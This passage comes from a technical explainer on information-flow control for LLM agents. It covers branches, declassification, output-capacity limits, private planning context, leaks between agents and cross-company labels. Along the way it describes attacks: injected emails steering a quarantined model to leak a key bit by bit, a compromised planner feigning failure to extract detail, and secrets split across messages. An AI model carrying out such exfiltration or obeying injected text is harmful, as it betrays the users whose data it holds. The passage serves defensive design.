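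A miss rate of 6.5 per cent is tolerable in an investigation but too high for removing labels automatically, because an attacker could keep rewording an email until its influence went undetected. NeuroTaint does not block calls or change labels while an agent is running. Ruth's firm could use it to find out which of last month's actions really depended on outside mail, and then divide the work between components differently.

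### Reading in a disposable branch

APPA keeps the cautious labels but lets the agent read data in a branch, which is a temporary copy of the conversation. Before each tool call, the code computes how the result would affect the context label. If the label would become stricter, the agent must either explicitly accept the stricter label or make the call in a branch.

Suppose the planner has to check whether a web page reports a recall. It sets the form of the answer, such as yes or no, and then opens a branch. The branch reads the page, and only the branch's label becomes untrusted. The code checks that the answer has the right form, passes it to the planner and discards the rest of the branch. If the planner abandons the branch, the planner's label doesn't change.

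A branch must begin with the planner's current label. Otherwise, a planner that had read the contract could open a branch marked as public and have it send out the contents. For the same reason, a branch helps only if the planner opens it before reading the restricted data. Discarding a branch doesn't undo its outside effects, such as a sent email.

The method becomes less certain when the branch returns an answer, because a manipulated branch can pick a false answer that has the right form. Checking the form does not make the answer trusted or public. Kravchenko and colleagues write that such validation "declassifies nothing". The answer keeps the branch's label unless whoever deploys the system has registered a rule that lowers it. APPA avoids lowering labels only as long as the planner doesn't need anything back from the branch.

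In tests on 20 simulated office workflows, each repeated ten times, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88 per cent of the runs with APPA. Without branches, it completed 56.5 per cent. When the researchers instead removed the part of APPA that lists permitted ways forward after a refusal, it completed 35 per cent. No attack succeeded in any of these versions, so both features helped the agent complete more runs without weakening security in these tests. However, the researchers designed the workflows themselves, and repeating one workflow ten times provides less evidence than testing ten different ones.

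### Declassification and endorsement

If the planner has already read the restricted data, or needs a result from it, somebody has to decide whether to lower a label. Declassification deliberately lets more readers see confidential data. Endorsement, the matching operation for integrity, treats untrusted data as trusted. In both cases, a person or a rule authorizes a flow that the labels would have stopped. Neither operation changes the data itself, so an endorsed email may still be false and a declassified contract may still be harmful to disclose.

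An attacker who could trigger these operations would not need to defeat the labels. The usual safeguard for declassification is robustness, which requires that untrusted data influence neither whether the system releases a secret nor which secret it releases. A tester can check this by holding the secrets fixed and varying the untrusted data, which must not change what an outsider learns about the secrets.

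Suppose Ruth tells the assistant to send Helga the March quantity from the demand forecast. If the code releases only that figure, the release is robust, because Ruth's instruction alone determined its content. If Ruth instead tells the assistant to send whatever figures Helga requests by email, Helga chooses what to learn, so the release is not robust even though Ruth authorised it.

LLMbda, the language for conversations described earlier, builds related restrictions into endorsement. In one example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a program endorses a secret password, which stays secret because endorsement can make data more trusted but cannot let anyone new read it. In another, untrusted data determines whether the program reaches the endorsement. The endorsement still runs, but its result remains untrusted, so a stranger's email cannot become trusted by causing the program to endorse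 it.

### How much a short answer can carry

A policy can also lower labels automatically for answers that are too short to do much harm. Costa and colleagues add an output type to each label and order the types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. The software that runs the quarantined model prevents it from writing anything outside the chosen type. A policy for the calendar tool could then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer but refuse an untrusted paragraph.

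An answer with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits.

| Answer | Possible values | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight departments | 8 | 3 |
| A date in the next 365 days | 365 | 8.5 |
| The order of eight list items | 40,320 | 15.3 |
| A six-digit ticket number | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| 128 yes-or-no answers | 2¹²⁸ | 128 |

The last row shows why a limit on each answer is not enough. Suppose a quarantined model has 128 invoices in its context and a file containing a 128-bit encryption key and an injected instruction. The planner asks whether each invoice is overdue and posts the answers on a page for suppliers. A policy that treats every yes-or-no answer as public would allow all 128. If the model follows the instruction and answers with the bits of the key, the page reveals the whole key.

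A system can prevent this by limiting the total. In *Trident* (2026), a monitor counts the capacity of every answer toward a limit. Whether a message contains an invoice counts as 1 bit, and which of three vendors sent it counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The two questions have 2 × 3 = 6 possible pairs of answers, so an injection can lead the planner into at most six situations. The monitor also counts one bit for whether a query or tool call succeeded. List lengths, optional fields and the order of items can carry information too, so the monitor either counts them or hides them.

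A small capacity protects integrity well when every permitted answer leads to an acceptable result. If the assistant sorts mail into eight folders, a stranger can get a message misfiled but cannot use a folder name to pass on an instruction to forward the contract. The stranger can only choose among actions that the planner has already prepared.

For confidentiality, the limit protects long secrets. An outsider who learns 10 bits of a random 128-bit key still faces 2¹¹⁸ possibilities.

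Some decisions and secrets are only one bit long. If the planner asks whether an email shows that Daniel has approved a payment, a false yes sends the money. If a competitor wants to know whether the firm will renew Helga's contract, a yes or no reveals the whole secret. The number of bits limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but not how bad the worst one is. Before accepting a restricted answer, a developer should therefore consider what would happen if an attacker chose each permitted value or an outsider learned it.

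FIDES provides little experimental evidence for this method, because Costa and colleagues tested a version that did not restrict output types. They had found such restrictions unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

When no rule covers a case, the system has to ask a person. In Prudentia, the extension of FIDES by Kolluri and colleagues, the planner can request an endorsement when it needs to read a hidden variable. Suppose a colleague emails Ruth a list of ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. If the planner reads the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and Ruth has to approve all ten calls individually. Endorsing the email first lets the planner read it, remain trusted and carry out all ten tasks.

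The planner can also decide that it doesn't need an endorsement. In one run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link. Prudentia's planner read the calendar entries and an email without asking, because it only had to reply to the user. The run required no approvals, although the link came from an untrusted email and the user would presumably click it. The planner had picked the email by its sender's address and ignored a lookalike from another domain. The policy check didn't affect that choice, because it covers tool calls and not what the assistant tells its user.

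Kolluri and colleagues measure how much supervision an agent needs by counting the approvals and endorsements in the tasks it completes. They also calculate the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals and endorsements. The table gives the results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025.

| Planner | Tasks completed with no human help (%) | With at most one intervention (%) | With no limit (%) | Interventions in completed tasks |
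|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential action | 24.3 | 54.4 | 62.5 | 48.2 |
| Basic with labels | 35.5 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1 | 60.8 | 64.3 | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1 | 66.1 | 69.8 | 16.4 |

The first two rows describe the same agent doing the same work. Labels alone removed a third of the approvals, because only calls that broke a policy needed one. Hiding data in variables reduced approvals much further. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was smaller with this model than with GPT-5, where it reduced interventions from 41.3 to 7.3.

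The number of interventions can be misleading when planners complete different numbers of tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES needed 7.8 interventions and the basic planner needed 59.4, but FIDES also completed fewer tasks (56.3 per cent, compared with 72.2 per cent). The share of tasks completed without intervention avoids this problem because a failed task lowers it.

The experiment does not show whether fewer requests make people more careful. No one was asked to approve calls during the tests. The researchers counted the calls that broke a policy and assumed a person would have approved them. Even the basic planner needed less than one approval per completed task, which is unlikely to tire anyone. Real assistants may ask much more often. Kolluri and colleagues also point out that policy checks can replace approvals only as a defence against attacks. A firm may still want a person to approve actions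 in order to catch the model's mistakes or satisfy a regulator.

Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue, but each endorsement carries more risk than an approval. Ruth sees only one recipient or one amount when she approves a call, whereas to endorse an email she has to judge whether anything in it could mislead the planner, including a sentence near the end of a long message. One mistake then puts at risk every later action that depends on the email. An attacker cannot suppress the endorsement request, because ordinary code triggers it, but may have written the text that Ruth is judging.

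Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the request to future work, but suggest that it show the labels and where the data came from. The request could also list the actions the planner expects to take, since Prudentia's planner already has to write such a list before it reads a variable. Ruth could then endorse the email for those ten actions only, and a payment that wasn't on the list would need separate approval.

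### Releasing secrets one message at a time

Prudentia has no matching operation for declassification. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and approving a single call takes the situation into account better than changing the label generally. Ruth may be happy for Helga to know the March quantity but not want a rival supplier to know it. If she declassified the whole forecast, the permitted-readers policy would no longer distinguish between Helga and the rival.

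Other systems release data without changing its label. In APPA, an approval covers one exact call and expires when the call runs, so the forecast stays confidential and the next message requires a new decision. *Agent libOS* ties each release to a particular sender, recipient and text, and to the versions of the documents the text came from. If the planner changes a word after Ruth has agreed, or if somebody updates the forecast, the release is no longer valid. These rules prevent an approval for one message from covering others, but they bring back the frequent requests that lead to fatigue.

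A firm can make routine releases easier by using ordinary code to remove the sensitive part, for instance by deleting account numbers or copying a single approved field. Whoever deploys APPA must register each such transformation and the labels it may accept and produce. The code must be correct for every input, which is realistic for fixed-format fields but much harder for free text.

For free text, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses a language model to judge whether a proposed output is unrelated to the protected records. The model may give only one of two answers, safe or blocked, because an explanation could reveal protected information. But each answer still carries one bit of information. If an agent can submit many guesses about a secret and see which ones the checker blocks, the answers could gradually disclose it, so the number of attempts also needs a limit.

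Text can also carry a secret without appearing related to it. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) reports experiments with small open-weight models that had a four-digit PIN in their context while they performed unrelated tasks with numbers. The researchers identified 48 per cent of the PINs exactly from about 20 outputs of one model, Qwen3-8B. Neither filters for near-copies of the PIN nor prompts that asked a model to check for leaks closed this channel.

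The attack requires the observer to calculate each output's probability under the same model, so it does not directly apply to a supplier who receives an occasional email from a commercial assistant. But it shows that a text can help to reveal the PIN even when a checker correctly finds nothing about the PIN in it. The paper recommends keeping credentials and sensitive records out of any context used to generate text for outsiders.

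## How much private context the planner needs

Some planning tasks depend on sensitive records. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to book a dinner for six colleagues on Thursday. One of them, Oskar, has coeliac disease, and even traces of gluten make him ill. Ruth's mailbox still contains a doctor's letter he once sent her to explain an absence. The planner has to find a restaurant where Oskar can eat safely, but the restaurant, the other guests and the company that hosts the planner's model have no reason to learn his diagnosis.

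Costa and colleagues did not account for that company, because they assumed that nobody could observe the traffic between the application and the model. Researchers who study private planning usually treat the host as "honest but curious", meaning that it runs the model correctly but may try to learn whatever it can from the text it receives.

### Four ways to plan the dinner

With full access, the planner reads the letter and can use everything in it. It can work out that a ramen bar is a poor choice, and that a gluten-free menu is not enough if the kitchen uses one fryer for everything. But only Ruth and Oskar are permitted readers of the letter, so the permitted-readers policy then blocks the email to the restaurant and the invitations to the other guests. Without the policy, the planner could send both, and might explain in the invitations why it chose the restaurant. Either way, the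 model's host receives the whole letter, including the dates of Oskar's absence.

The planner could instead work with placeholders. In *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a small model on the user's device picks out the sensitive parts of each text and proposes a typed placeholder for each, such as `DIET_1`. Ordinary code makes the replacements, keeps a table of the real values, and restores them just before a tool runs. The placeholders resemble the hidden variables in FIDES, except that a model, rather than a label, determines what to hide, so anything the model misses reaches the outside planner. Under the strictest settings, 16 to 20 per cent of the private items still reached it.

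The planner also receives the placeholder's type. `DIET_1` reveals that a guest has a special diet, and `MEDICAL_CONDITION_1` would reveal more. The planner can pass `DIET_1` to a restaurant search that filters by diet. Without such a tool, it can't account for the diet, because it can't apply its knowledge of food to a hidden value. Yuan and colleagues describe the same problem in travel planning, where a model that isn't given the destination can't use its knowledge of the place. A false value would be worse than a placeholder. If the code replaced "gluten" with "lactose", the planner would book a restaurant with good dairy-free food for a guest who avoids gluten.

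Third, the component that holds the letter can supply a coarser fact, such as "one guest eats gluten-free". *PrivScope* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges each type of information on a ladder from vague to exact. An address can become a neighbourhood, a city or a region, and "tooth pain" can become "dental concern" or "health concern". Before deployment, the developer tries typical tasks, starting with the vaguest level, and records the first level at which the outside model gives a usable answer. After deployment, the code sends facts only at that level. The exact values stay on the user's device, where a local model uses them to choose among the outside model's suggestions. *PlanTwin* (2026) extends the approach to a whole working environment. Its outside planner sees only an abstract description and returns a plan, which local code checks and carries out.

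The right level of detail for Oskar is hard to find. Plenty of people avoid gluten by choice, so "gluten-free" reveals little, but it could lead the planner to pick a restaurant whose food makes him ill. "Not even traces of gluten" should get him a safe meal, but many people would guess the diagnosis from it. Alternatively, the planner could send a list of ten restaurants to the component that holds the letter and get back the suitable ones. The planner would then never receive the diet, but it would have a strong hint if every pizzeria and bakery disappeared from the list.

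A less detailed fact drawn from the letter also keeps the letter's label until somebody declassifies it. Oskar is the best person to do that, since he can decide what he wants a restaurant to know.

Finally, a trusted planner on Ruth's own computer could read the letter and send a stronger outside model only the questions that the planner can't answer itself. The question "Which cuisines are easy to cook without any gluten?" reveals a dietary restriction but not whose it is. However, the local planner may make a poor plan or fail to query the outside model when it needs to.

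Even a question without names can reveal what the user is doing. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health authority dividing scarce medical supplies among hospitals. With every name and number removed, the request still suggests an emergency. In 100 test tasks with such details removed, the outside model's first guess about the setting or the type of problem was right 93 to 99 per cent of the time. The paper's system, PriCon, restates the problem mathematically and then sets it in a different story, so that the hospital problem becomes one about routing data through networks. The local model translates the solution back. With PriCon, correct first guesses fell to about zero.

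PriCon could disguise the search for a date that suits six people by moving the problem into a different story with the same structure. This would not work for the question about gluten, because the answer depends on facts about food. Wang and colleagues make the same exception for questions about a particular medication, and suggest using a local knowledge base to answer them.

Other designs control what the local model sends or reveals. In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) trained a small model to remove needless private details from a question before an outside model sees it. In *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026), the outside model receives only text that the user has approved and returns its probabilities for the next word. A small local model that has also read the private context then influences which word comes next. The answer can still reveal some of that context, so the protocol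 limits how much more it reveals than an answer produced without the context would.

### What the restrictions cost

The table compares success rates with full and restricted data.

| Arrangement | Task | Full data (%) | Restricted data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders (Yuan and colleagues) | Airline customer service | 84.7 | 64.0 |
| Placeholders (Yuan and colleagues) | Retail customer service | 89.8 | 58.5 |
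| Coarser facts (Seeam and colleagues) | Finding a clinic, GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 82 |
| Coarser facts (Seeam and colleagues) | Finding a clinic, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 | 84 |
| Local model with outside help (Huang and colleagues) | Medical exam questions | 79.5 | 66.7 |
| Disguised questions (Wang and colleagues) | Reasoning, planning and coding | 100 | 100 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the arrangements by these figures, but the figures suggest that the drop in performance depends on whether the planner needs the hidden information to choose its next step. Protecting only the contents of tool records lowered scores by about five percentage points in the airline tests and two in the retail tests. Hiding names, email addresses and dates as well lowered them by another 15 to 18 points.

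The planner's method also matters. On GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research questions, a planner that worked step by step fell from 58.3 to 31.7 per cent under the strictest protection, while one that pursued several lines of enquiry in parallel stayed at 60 per cent. The comparison used only 20 questions, so it is weak evidence.

The loss in the clinic searches was small partly because the measure was generous. Three models judged whether an answer was usable, but with coarser facts GPT-4o-mini repeated only 54 per cent of the clinics it had suggested with full data, and Gemini repeated 70 per cent. Ruth could likewise get a list that counts as usable but leaves out the best restaurant. Coarser facts still did much better than standard redaction software, which reduced the success rates to 73 and 63 per cent because it often removed or damaged details such as the location.

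In the medical test, the local model scored 60.7 per cent alone, and GPT-4o scored 79.5 per cent with the complete questions. Help from GPT-4o on the rewritten questions recovered about a third of that gap. Across the methods tested, about 7 per cent of rewritten questions also contained a sensitive detail that the original did not support. The rewriting added a pet Chihuahua to one question about a child's heart, but an invented allergy in Ruth's request would be more serious.

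PriCon's perfect score is hard to interpret because the outside model also solved every task when it received the request undisguised. Disguising the request took an average of 5.6 to 7.2 rounds of questions instead of one, and several times as much text. One of the "local" models was GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI offers only as a hosted service.

A firm can run a local model on its own servers as well as on a laptop. Ruth's employer could run a large open-weight model this way, which would keep the letter away from an outside host and sacrifice less planning ability than using the small models in these tests. The planner could still mention the diagnosis in an invitation, however.

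### What a task needs and what is appropriate

Data minimisation is the principle that nobody should collect, use or share more personal data than a purpose requires. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) apply it to agents, which should expose a sensitive fact only if their task requires it. They trace the principle to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, American rules on health records and Quebec's privacy law. They interpret these laws as also limiting sharing inside an organisation, but call the legal status of messages between agents an open question.

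Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Huang and colleagues list the theory's five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes. Oskar sent Ruth information about his own health, in confidence, to explain an absence. If she used it to decide who gets a promotion, the flow would no longer be appropriate, even though only the transmission principle would have changed.

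A list of permitted readers records only one of the five parameters, the recipient. Ruth is on the list for Oskar's letter, so a policy check allows the assistant to show her the letter whether she is approving sick leave or comparing candidates for promotion. If Oskar added the restaurant to the list so that the kitchen could prepare his meal, the check would also allow the assistant to give the restaurant his diagnosis for a customer survey.

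A developer could write each label as a set of pairs, each naming a reader and a purpose, such as (restaurant, Thursday's dinner). Joining two labels would still take their intersection. But the policy check would then need the purpose of each tool call. If the planner supplies the purpose, a hijacked planner can supply a false one. Ordinary code could take the purpose from Ruth's request, but only if she picks it from a menu or a model interprets her words.

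Huang and colleagues reduce the theory to a test of whether the outside model needs the information for the task. A peanut allergy passes this test when the question is about snacks for a hike and fails when it is about renaming computer files. Software that removes every health detail would wrongly withhold the allergy in the first case, and software that removes only names would wrongly share it in the second. The researchers acknowledge that their test leaves out parts of the theory, which also covers people's roles and what recipients later do with the information.

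A task can also require information that would be inappropriate to give the planner. If Ruth asked which colleagues are likely to be ill next winter so that she could leave them off a project, the assistant would need their medical details to answer well. Data minimisation, applied only to the task as Ruth stated it, would allow the planner to have those details, but contextual integrity gives a reason to refuse.

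### When nobody knows the need in advance

The usual argument for giving each component only what its task needs can be set out in four steps:

1. A component cannot leak or misuse data that it has never received.
2. For every task, some of the available data is necessary and the rest is not.
3. Somebody can tell which is which before the component starts.
4. Therefore each component should receive only the necessary data.

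The third premise is weak for a planner, because the data it needs depends on the steps it chooses. For the dinner, the planner at first seems to need only a date and the number of guests. Its input doesn't mention that anyone has a special diet, so nothing prompts it to request that information. Diet becomes important only when the one restaurant with a free table turns out to serve fondue. In data-dependent tasks, the next step may even depend on the contents of a document that nobody has opened yet.

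When the same kind of task recurs, developers can often find out beforehand what private context the planner needs. Seeam and colleagues do this for clinic searches, using trial runs to choose a level of detail, and a firm could do the same for restaurant bookings. For example, it could have the assistant always ask every guest about dietary requirements, so that the question reveals nothing about Oskar. This won't work for an unusual request that the firm has never tried.

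Alternatively, the planner could start with very little and ask for more when a plan fails. Seeam and colleagues point out that giving increasingly exact answers reveals hardly more than giving the last one immediately, since the last answer already implies the vaguer ones. However, the planner decides when its plan has failed, so a compromised planner could keep reporting failure until it had every detail. The component that holds the data needs a limit on how much detail it will reveal, and should ask Oskar or Ruth before exceeding that limit.

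A component should start with little private context, and somebody other than that component should judge each request for more. Some tasks will still fail because nothing in the planner's input indicates that it needs more.

### Private data in messages between agents

*AgentLeak* tests how well agents keep to data minimisation when they divide work. El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. The typical scenario has 29 sensitive fields, and the task requires three of them. Two experts in each area decided beforehand which fields the task required, so the weak premise is built into the benchmark. A sensitive field that the task doesn't require counts as a leak if it appears in a message, the shared memory or the final output.

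The researchers ran each scenario with five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. With two agents, at least one field leaked in the messages between them in 68.8 per cent of runs and in the final output in 27.2 per cent. With a single agent, the final output leaked in 43.2 per cent of runs. In 41.7 per cent of the two-agent runs, the messages or the shared memory leaked but the output did not, so an auditor who checked only the output would have missed the leak.

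El Yagoubi and colleagues count needless sharing inside the system as leakage, and say that it need not be a breach. These figures therefore do not mean that outsiders obtained private data in two-thirds of the runs. If a coordinator passes a patient's diagnosis to a scheduling agent, the hospital still controls the information, but a compromised agent or a carelessly kept log could now expose it.

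This definition also affects the comparison with single agents. A single agent sends no internal messages, so it cannot leak through them, but it has all 29 fields in its context. Under a strict reading of data minimisation, that would be excessive too. Comparing the final outputs is fairer, and the pairs of agents did better on those, although the researchers note that the pairs also had more structured instructions.

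The share of runs with leaks in messages ranged from 28.1 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2 per cent for Mistral Large. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may share less. The paper seems to overstate the role of attackers. In the main experiment, the rate without attacks was 69.3 per cent, slightly above the overall rate, and most of this sharing evidently happened because agents passed on everything they had. The paper attributes the high overall rate to attacks because smaller tests without them found leaks between agents in only 28 to 35 per cent of runs.

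Ruth's planner might do the same by asking the web-research agent to find a restaurant "for Oskar, who has coeliac disease". A permitted-readers policy would stop the agent from repeating this in a web search, but it might not stop the planner from sending it to the agent, because the labels list people and not components. A developer who wants to limit sharing inside the assistant has to treat each component as a separate recipient.

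A filter on final outputs cannot do this. In one of the *AgentLeak* tests, such a filter reduced leaks in outputs from 48 to 1 per cent but left internal leaks at 31 per cent. In a separate test with 120 scenarios, the researchers also filtered internal messages and memory, removing every field that the experts had not approved. Internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, and the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. When they prohibited all sharing of sensitive data in another 50 scenarios, agents completed only 35 to 65 per cent of tasks. Selective sharing interfered with tasks much less than a complete ban, but it relied on experts who already knew what each task required.

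### Reading everything and checking what leaves

If nobody can say in advance what the planner needs, a developer might let it read everything and check what it sends. FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, does this by combining labels on individual records with the safe-or-blocked checker described earlier. The firm first registers each sensitive record, listing its owner and the people who may receive it. Code outside the agent tracks which records the agent reads, and a summary inherits the restrictions of every record it is based on. When the agent writes to someone not on an approved list, the separate checker compares the text with the protected records and allows or blocks it.

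The planner could therefore still ask a restaurant for a table for six after reading Oskar's letter, whereas a label on the whole context would prevent that request. FlowSeal protects against outsiders who try to persuade the agent to disclose private information, for instance by presenting the disclosure as ordinary shared work. But it hides nothing from the planner or its host, and its threat model leaves out prompt injection.

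Three new attacks of this kind extracted 44 to 76 per cent of the sensitive items from an agent that relied on detailed privacy instructions in its prompt. With FlowSeal, the same attacks extracted 0.5 to 2.3 per cent, and none of the eight attacks tested extracted more than 3.3 per cent. The agent with FlowSeal completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best of the five alternatives, which leaked far more under the new attacks.

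The checker is essential to this balance. When a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient replaced it, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. A rule that allowed every such message raised leakage to 24.9 per cent in the one attack tested this way.

The harmless tasks were easier than the dinner, because none of them required private information. In a second test, closer to Oskar's case, people made legitimate requests for sensitive records that the owner was willing to share if asked. The agent with FlowSeal shared only 32.7 per cent of the records, while agents with the other defences shared between 61 and 86 per cent. It also asked for consent less often. FlowSeal is therefore good at preventing improper disclosures but much worse at making appropriate ones. In Oskar's case, the assistant might never ask whether it can tell the restaurant what he can't eat, even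 though he might be happy to agree.

### Harmless pieces that add up

Suppose the planner leaves out the diagnosis and every name. The booking lists one guest who needs a meal without any trace of gluten, will arrive late, and needs a parking space. Three of the six guests will arrive late and two are driving, but only Oskar is doing both. Any colleague who sees the booking can identify him and can probably guess the diagnosis.

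Labels don't show this risk. If everyone may read each of the three facts, the join rule lets everyone read their combination too.

Seeam and colleagues gave a model the full text of requests that an assistant had prepared for an outside model, and asked it to work out the user's private details. It recovered 64.3 per cent of them from unprotected requests, 29.3 per cent after standard redaction and 23.1 per cent with PrivScope. Some private details were still in the text, so the test does not isolate the effect of combining facts. Even with PrivScope, 88 per cent of the requests revealed at least one sensitive fact outright.

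Huang and colleagues come closer to separating the two effects. They had GPT-4o-mini check whether questions rewritten by four privacy systems disclosed a private detail directly or allowed somebody to identify the user by combining clues. It found a risk from combined clues in 34.6 to 50.8 per cent of the questions, depending on the system. The system with the fewest direct disclosures, at 15.8 per cent, had the highest rate of risk from combined clues. Its heavy paraphrasing removed the sensitive words but kept the surrounding story. These are one model's judgements, and nobody tried to identify a real person from the questions.

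Checking the whole message is therefore safer than checking each fact separately. PrivScope's local model sees all the facts together when it decides which ones the outside model needs. But an assistant can also release the facts in separate messages. FlowSeal suggests that an attacker could split one protected fact across several harmless-looking messages that would each pass the checker, but it does not test this.

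To catch such a split, the code would have to record everything it has told each recipient and check each new message together with the earlier ones. For the dinner, it would need separate records for the restaurant, the other guests and the model's host, because each has received different pieces. The records still could not show what a recipient knows from elsewhere, and a colleague who remembers that Oskar was away in the spring needs fewer clues than a stranger.

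## Messages between agents that serve different people

Many businesses now use AI agents to deal with customers, so Ruth's assistant may have to negotiate with one. Suppose Helga's company has a sales agent, and Ruth asks the assistant to get a price for next year's bearings. The planner has to tell the sales agent how many bearings Ruth's firm expects to need, a figure from the confidential demand forecast. The sales agent calculates its price from its owner's costs, which are also confidential.

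Inside Ruth's firm, a developer can label every source and write the policies, but nobody has that authority over both companies. Ko, Jeong and colleagues add that agents serving different companies may put their owners' interests ahead of the joint task (*Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, 2025). The companies also keep separate logs, so neither can easily trace a bad decision to its source. Ruth's firm cannot inspect the sales agent's model, instructions or memory.

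The replies cause a further difficulty, because the planner has to read them before it can decide what to do. The sales agent may answer that the usual bearing is out of stock until May, that a similar one is available, and that two smaller deliveries would cost less. Hiding this reply in a variable doesn't help, and no plan could contain a branch for every possible answer. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, argue that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES assume that trusted sources can determine the plan in advance, which is no longer true here. FIDES would let the planner read the reply, but the trusted-context policy would then block the order.

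### Labels with owners

*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) describes labels that record who imposed each restriction on a piece of data, as well as who may read it, for programs whose users distrust one another. Each restriction has an owner and a list of readers, written {owner: readers}. A label can contain restrictions from several owners, and a principal may read the data only if every owner's list allows it. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result keeps all the restrictions of both.

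Only the owner of a restriction may relax it. A program that acts for an owner can add readers to that owner's list or remove the list, but it cannot change anybody else's. In their longer paper from 2000, *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov state the rule for changing a label L₁ to L₂ as

L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A

where L_A contains a restriction with no readers at all for every principal that the program acts for. These empty lists are stricter than anything those principals could have required, so their own restrictions pass the test whatever L₂ contains. Every other owner's restriction must still be in L₂, at least as strict as before.

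In the negotiation over bearings, let Buyer stand for Ruth's firm and Supplier for Helga's company.

| Data | Readers allowed by Buyer | Readers allowed by Supplier | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity from the forecast | Buyer, Supplier | anyone | Buyer, Supplier |
| Supplier's costs | anyone | Supplier | Supplier |
| Price as first calculated | Buyer, Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
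| Price as sent to Ruth | Buyer, Supplier | Buyer, Supplier | Buyer, Supplier |

Ruth's firm has added Supplier to its list for this one quantity. The sales agent's price depends on both the quantity and the costs, so at first only Helga's company may read it. Helga's company then adds Buyer to its own list and sends the price.

Ruth may want to show the price to a rival supplier to get a better offer. Her firm can add the rival to its own list, but the restriction from Helga's company still blocks the message. Helga's company cannot pass the price to its steel mill without consent from Ruth's firm, because the price might reveal the forecast. A single merged list of readers would also block both messages, but it wouldn't show whose consent was missing.

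Each release can still reveal some information. Myers and Liskov describe a tax program that uses its maker's secret database to fill in a customer's form. The maker removes its own restriction from the finished form so that the customer can read it. A customer who requested many forms could learn about the database, but they note that this does no practical harm if each form costs more than the information is worth. But a sales agent usually gives quotations for free. If Ruth's planner asked for prices at fifty different quantities, it could probably work out much of the supplier's cost structure, so Helga's company would need to limit the number of quotations.

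### Enforcing a label on another company's machine

Labels restrict the sales agent only if something on its side enforces them. Myers and Liskov assume a trusted platform that checks every program, and say that owners cannot expect unencrypted data to stay confidential on a platform they do not trust.

*Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, 2008) extended such labels to networks without requiring one machine that everybody trusts. In its system, DStar, each machine runs a program called an exporter, and other programs can reach the network only through it. The exporter translates between its machine's labels and the network's. The owner of each restriction decides which exporters to trust to enforce it. An exporter sends a restricted message only if the owners of all the message's restrictions trust the receiving exporter.

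With DStar, Ruth's firm would have to decide explicitly whether to trust the supplier's machine with the forecast, but the software cannot assess whether that decision is wise. Zeldovich and colleagues built DStar for experimental operating systems that track information flow themselves. On an ordinary Linux machine, it has to trust all the software. No exporter can stop Helga, who is allowed to read the quantity, from telling a competitor in person.

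Unless the firm has some assurance about the other machine, it should treat sending as final, as it would with an outside translation service. Before adding Supplier to a list, it should ask what would happen if the supplier ignored the label.

### Replies from an opaque agent

Data can also lose its label when it is sent to another agent and returned in the reply. Suppose the planner tells the sales agent that the firm needs 40,000 bearings, and the reply repeats the figure. If the code labelled everything from outside as public, the planner could then put the figure into a web search. Myers and Liskov warn that two systems must choose the labels on their connections carefully so that "labels cannot be laundered by a round trip".

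Since Ruth's firm cannot see how the sales agent produces its replies, the cautious rule is to assume that each reply depends on everything the firm has sent it:

ℓ_reply = ℓ_sent ⊔ ℓ_agent

Here ℓ_sent is the join of the labels on everything sent to that agent, including in earlier conversations, because the agent may remember them. ℓ_agent is the label the developer has chosen for the agent, and it should at least mark the agent's output as untrusted. Sandhu's advice to treat every possible flow through an unknown program as an actual flow leads to the same rule.

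The rule causes label creep. Once the sales agent has received the forecast quantity, even its notice about Christmas opening hours carries the forecast's restrictions, and starting a new conversation doesn't remove them.

The rule also misses some flows. If the sales agent tells a haulier about the 40,000 bearings and the haulier's agent then contacts Ruth's assistant, the code labels that message according to what Ruth's firm has sent the haulier, which may be nothing. The rule also cannot detect what the sales agent tells other customers, or what else went into a reply, such as another customer's secrets or an injected instruction that somebody emailed to the sales agent. The untrusted label accounts for the risk of injection, but Ruth's firm cannot know about a third party's restrictions unless the supplier reports them.

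### Signed messages and agent protocols

As with messages inside the firm, a valid signature shows that Helga's company sent a message and that nobody altered it. It does not show that the price is honest or that the sales agent was free of outside influence. Ko and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises an agent in one organisation and plants plausible instructions in its output, which a second organisation then trusts. The signature on such a message would still be valid. A signature therefore justifies adding Supplier to the label's list of possible writers, but never removing anyone else from it.

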